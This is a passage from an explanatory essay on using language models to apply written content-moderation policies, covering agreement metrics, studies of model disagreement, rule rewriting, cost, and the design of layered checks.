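The difference matters most when nearly everything gets the same label. In the earlier example of a classifier and a reviewer who agreed on 920 of 1,000 posts, the average removal rate was 0.08, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.147 and AC1 is 0.91, compared with a kappa of 0.46. AC1 will therefore often be higher than kappa for the same verdicts.

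Two downloadable models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had an AC1 of 0.78 on the moderated posts and higher scores on the other groups. With eleven possible labels, this means they labelled about one moderated post in five differently.

Majumdar and colleagues then prompted both models to quote the rules that supported each decision. When the models chose the same label, they cited much the same rules, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between how often each model cited each rule. When their labels differed, the correlation was only 0.58. For example, Gemma might cite the definition of rudeness where Qwen cited an exception to it. The rule a model cites may not be what caused its verdict, but this pattern suggests that many disagreements came from different readings of the text rather than random errors.

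Two of the researchers compared the models' decisions in each case where the models disagreed, but they agreed only weakly on which reading was better (kappa of 0.27). Like the examiners and judges in the disability system, two readers can share a text and still apply different standards.

A model that has learned a different set of rules can still apply a policy poorly when given its full text. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier trained on its own fixed categories, scored 0.14 on random posts. Giving it Bluesky's full policy raised its score to 0.24, but the general-purpose model it came from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

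### Rewriting a rule until judges agree

Courts have long had to deal with people who interpret the same text differently, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) borrows two of the legal system's remedies. The researchers took 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude and asked five models whether the answers in real conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

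They measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the judges thinks an answer complies, then

H = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 if the judges are unanimous and 1 if they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five judges gives 0.72.

One remedy was to tell every judge how to interpret a rule, for instance by its narrow wording or its broader purpose. The researchers tried 12 such strategies on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. Judges without such instructions had the highest or nearly the highest entropy for all five rules. The best strategy varied by rule, so a company would have to test which one suits each part of its policy.

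The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another judged conversations under each wording using all 12 strategies. The researchers kept the wordings that produced the least disagreement. One rule originally required that a response "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" and other degrading treatment. After it was changed to require that a response not "promote or condone" them, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

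The new rule demands less than the original. A strict judge could say that a pancake recipe breaks the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but every judge would pass the recipe under the new rule. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but a company that wanted its model to speak out against torture would have lost that requirement. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

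### Finding the cases that need a person

Some disagreement may remain however carefully a company writes its policy, so it helps to know where to expect it. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, showed 1,854 Americans pairs of invented social media posts and asked which was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six reasoning models judged the same pairs. In some pairs, one post contained a much worse slur than the other, which made the choice easy. In others, both contained the same slur or none, so the judge had to consider details such as the topic, the author or the replies.

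When the slurs were the same, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. For a single pair, the length of a model's reasoning correlated only weakly with the time a person took (0.15 to 0.19). When Davidson averaged the results for each combination of slurs, the correlations rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

The models chose the same post as the person on 75% to 95% of the pairs they reasoned about least, but on only 51% to 63% of the fifth of pairs they reasoned about most. Random choice would match on 50%. A company could therefore send the cases with the longest reasoning to a human reviewer. This may work better than using a classifier's confidence, which is often high when the classifier is wrong, but the study did not compare the two. Only one person judged each pair, so it is unclear whether other people would have agreed with that person more often than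 the models did.

### Cost, delay and long policies

Reading a policy for every post takes time and computing power. In some launches, OpenAI has spent as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. It says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

The cost may be manageable for a medium-sized platform. Running Gemini 3.5 on Majumdar and colleagues' 4,000 posts cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, judging all 1.14 billion posts they collected from Bluesky over ten months would cost about $14 million. Gemma 4, which anyone can run without paying for each request, handled about 49 posts a minute with the full policy, so roughly 50 copies could have kept pace with Bluesky on average. CoPE is faster still, judging a post in under a fifth of a second.

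But cheaper models may read less carefully. When GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with Opus in Cisco's tests, Nano was stricter 93% of the time because it reacted to harmful words and missed the exceptions that followed.

Larger models also have trouble with exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations, each with three versions of a policy, and asked for the exact set of rules the conversation broke.

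| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
| The same, in newly invented terms | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

The test is strict because a mistake on any one rule counts as a failure. If mistakes on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would need about 96% accuracy on each rule to get either of its first two scores. Its drop from 54.0% to 35.3% could therefore come from having more rules to check. By the same calculation, gpt-oss-safeguard's per-rule accuracy fell from about 94% to 87%, so exceptions seem to have confused it.

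gpt-oss-safeguard's score on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers asked it about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant context. But judging 29 rules separately takes 29 requests for each conversation. *LPG* (2026) describes a compromise in which the model first picks out the rules that seem relevant and then checks only those. This should take less time and compute, though it gives the model another chance to miss an exception.

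A platform that only needs to decide whether to remove a post can tolerate some of these mistakes, because it will still remove a post that breaks three rules if the model finds only two. The mistakes matter more when a user appeals and needs to know which rule the post broke. Newer models will probably make fewer of them.

### When every layer reads alike

Disagreement between layers can reveal a mistake, as the successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon did at Meta. If the same model reads the same text at every layer, a company loses that signal and most of the protection a second check should add.

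One reply is to keep the shared policy but apply it with different models. Berlin and Swanda recommend models from different companies, because models from one family tend to share biases, so their agreement doesn't prove that the policy is clear. They treat each disagreement as a possible gap in the policy instead of letting the majority decide. A company can run this test routinely on a sample of posts without giving users inconsistent verdicts.

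Having different readers apply the same policy won't catch a mistake in the policy itself, such as the permission for romantic chats with children in Meta's old chatbot guidelines. Catching such mistakes still requires people who judge cases without seeing the detailed policy.

An organization can also reasonably demand less uniformity where missing a violation would cause extreme harm. Little harm results if all of a discussion site's layers miss the same kinds of rudeness. For biological weapons, separately trained layers like OpenAI's may be worth having despite the extra contradictions between them.

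### Agreement on the wrong answer

More detail can also lock in a bad decision. Under the medium version of the privacy rule, every careful reader removes the post seeking help to find the missing man, so neither an appeal against the removal nor a comparison between layers would reveal a problem. A bad edit to a shared text also spreads faster, because a model that reads the policy applies the new wording to the next post. Retraining a classifier takes time, during which someone may notice the mistake.

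However, a mistake in a written policy is much easier to find and correct than one spread across thousands of labels. Someone who learns that the site removed the appeal can point to the words "medical details" and propose an exception. If a conventional classifier had removed it, engineers might not know which training examples led to the removal.

A company can also test an edit before using it. Cisco runs each revised document on the same set of conversations to check that it resolves the disagreement without causing new ones, and a person must approve every change. For the privacy rule, the site could run the old and new versions on last month's posts and read every post whose verdict changed. This could reveal, for example, that the new exception for missing people also allows a man to ask where his former wife has moved by claiming that she is missing.
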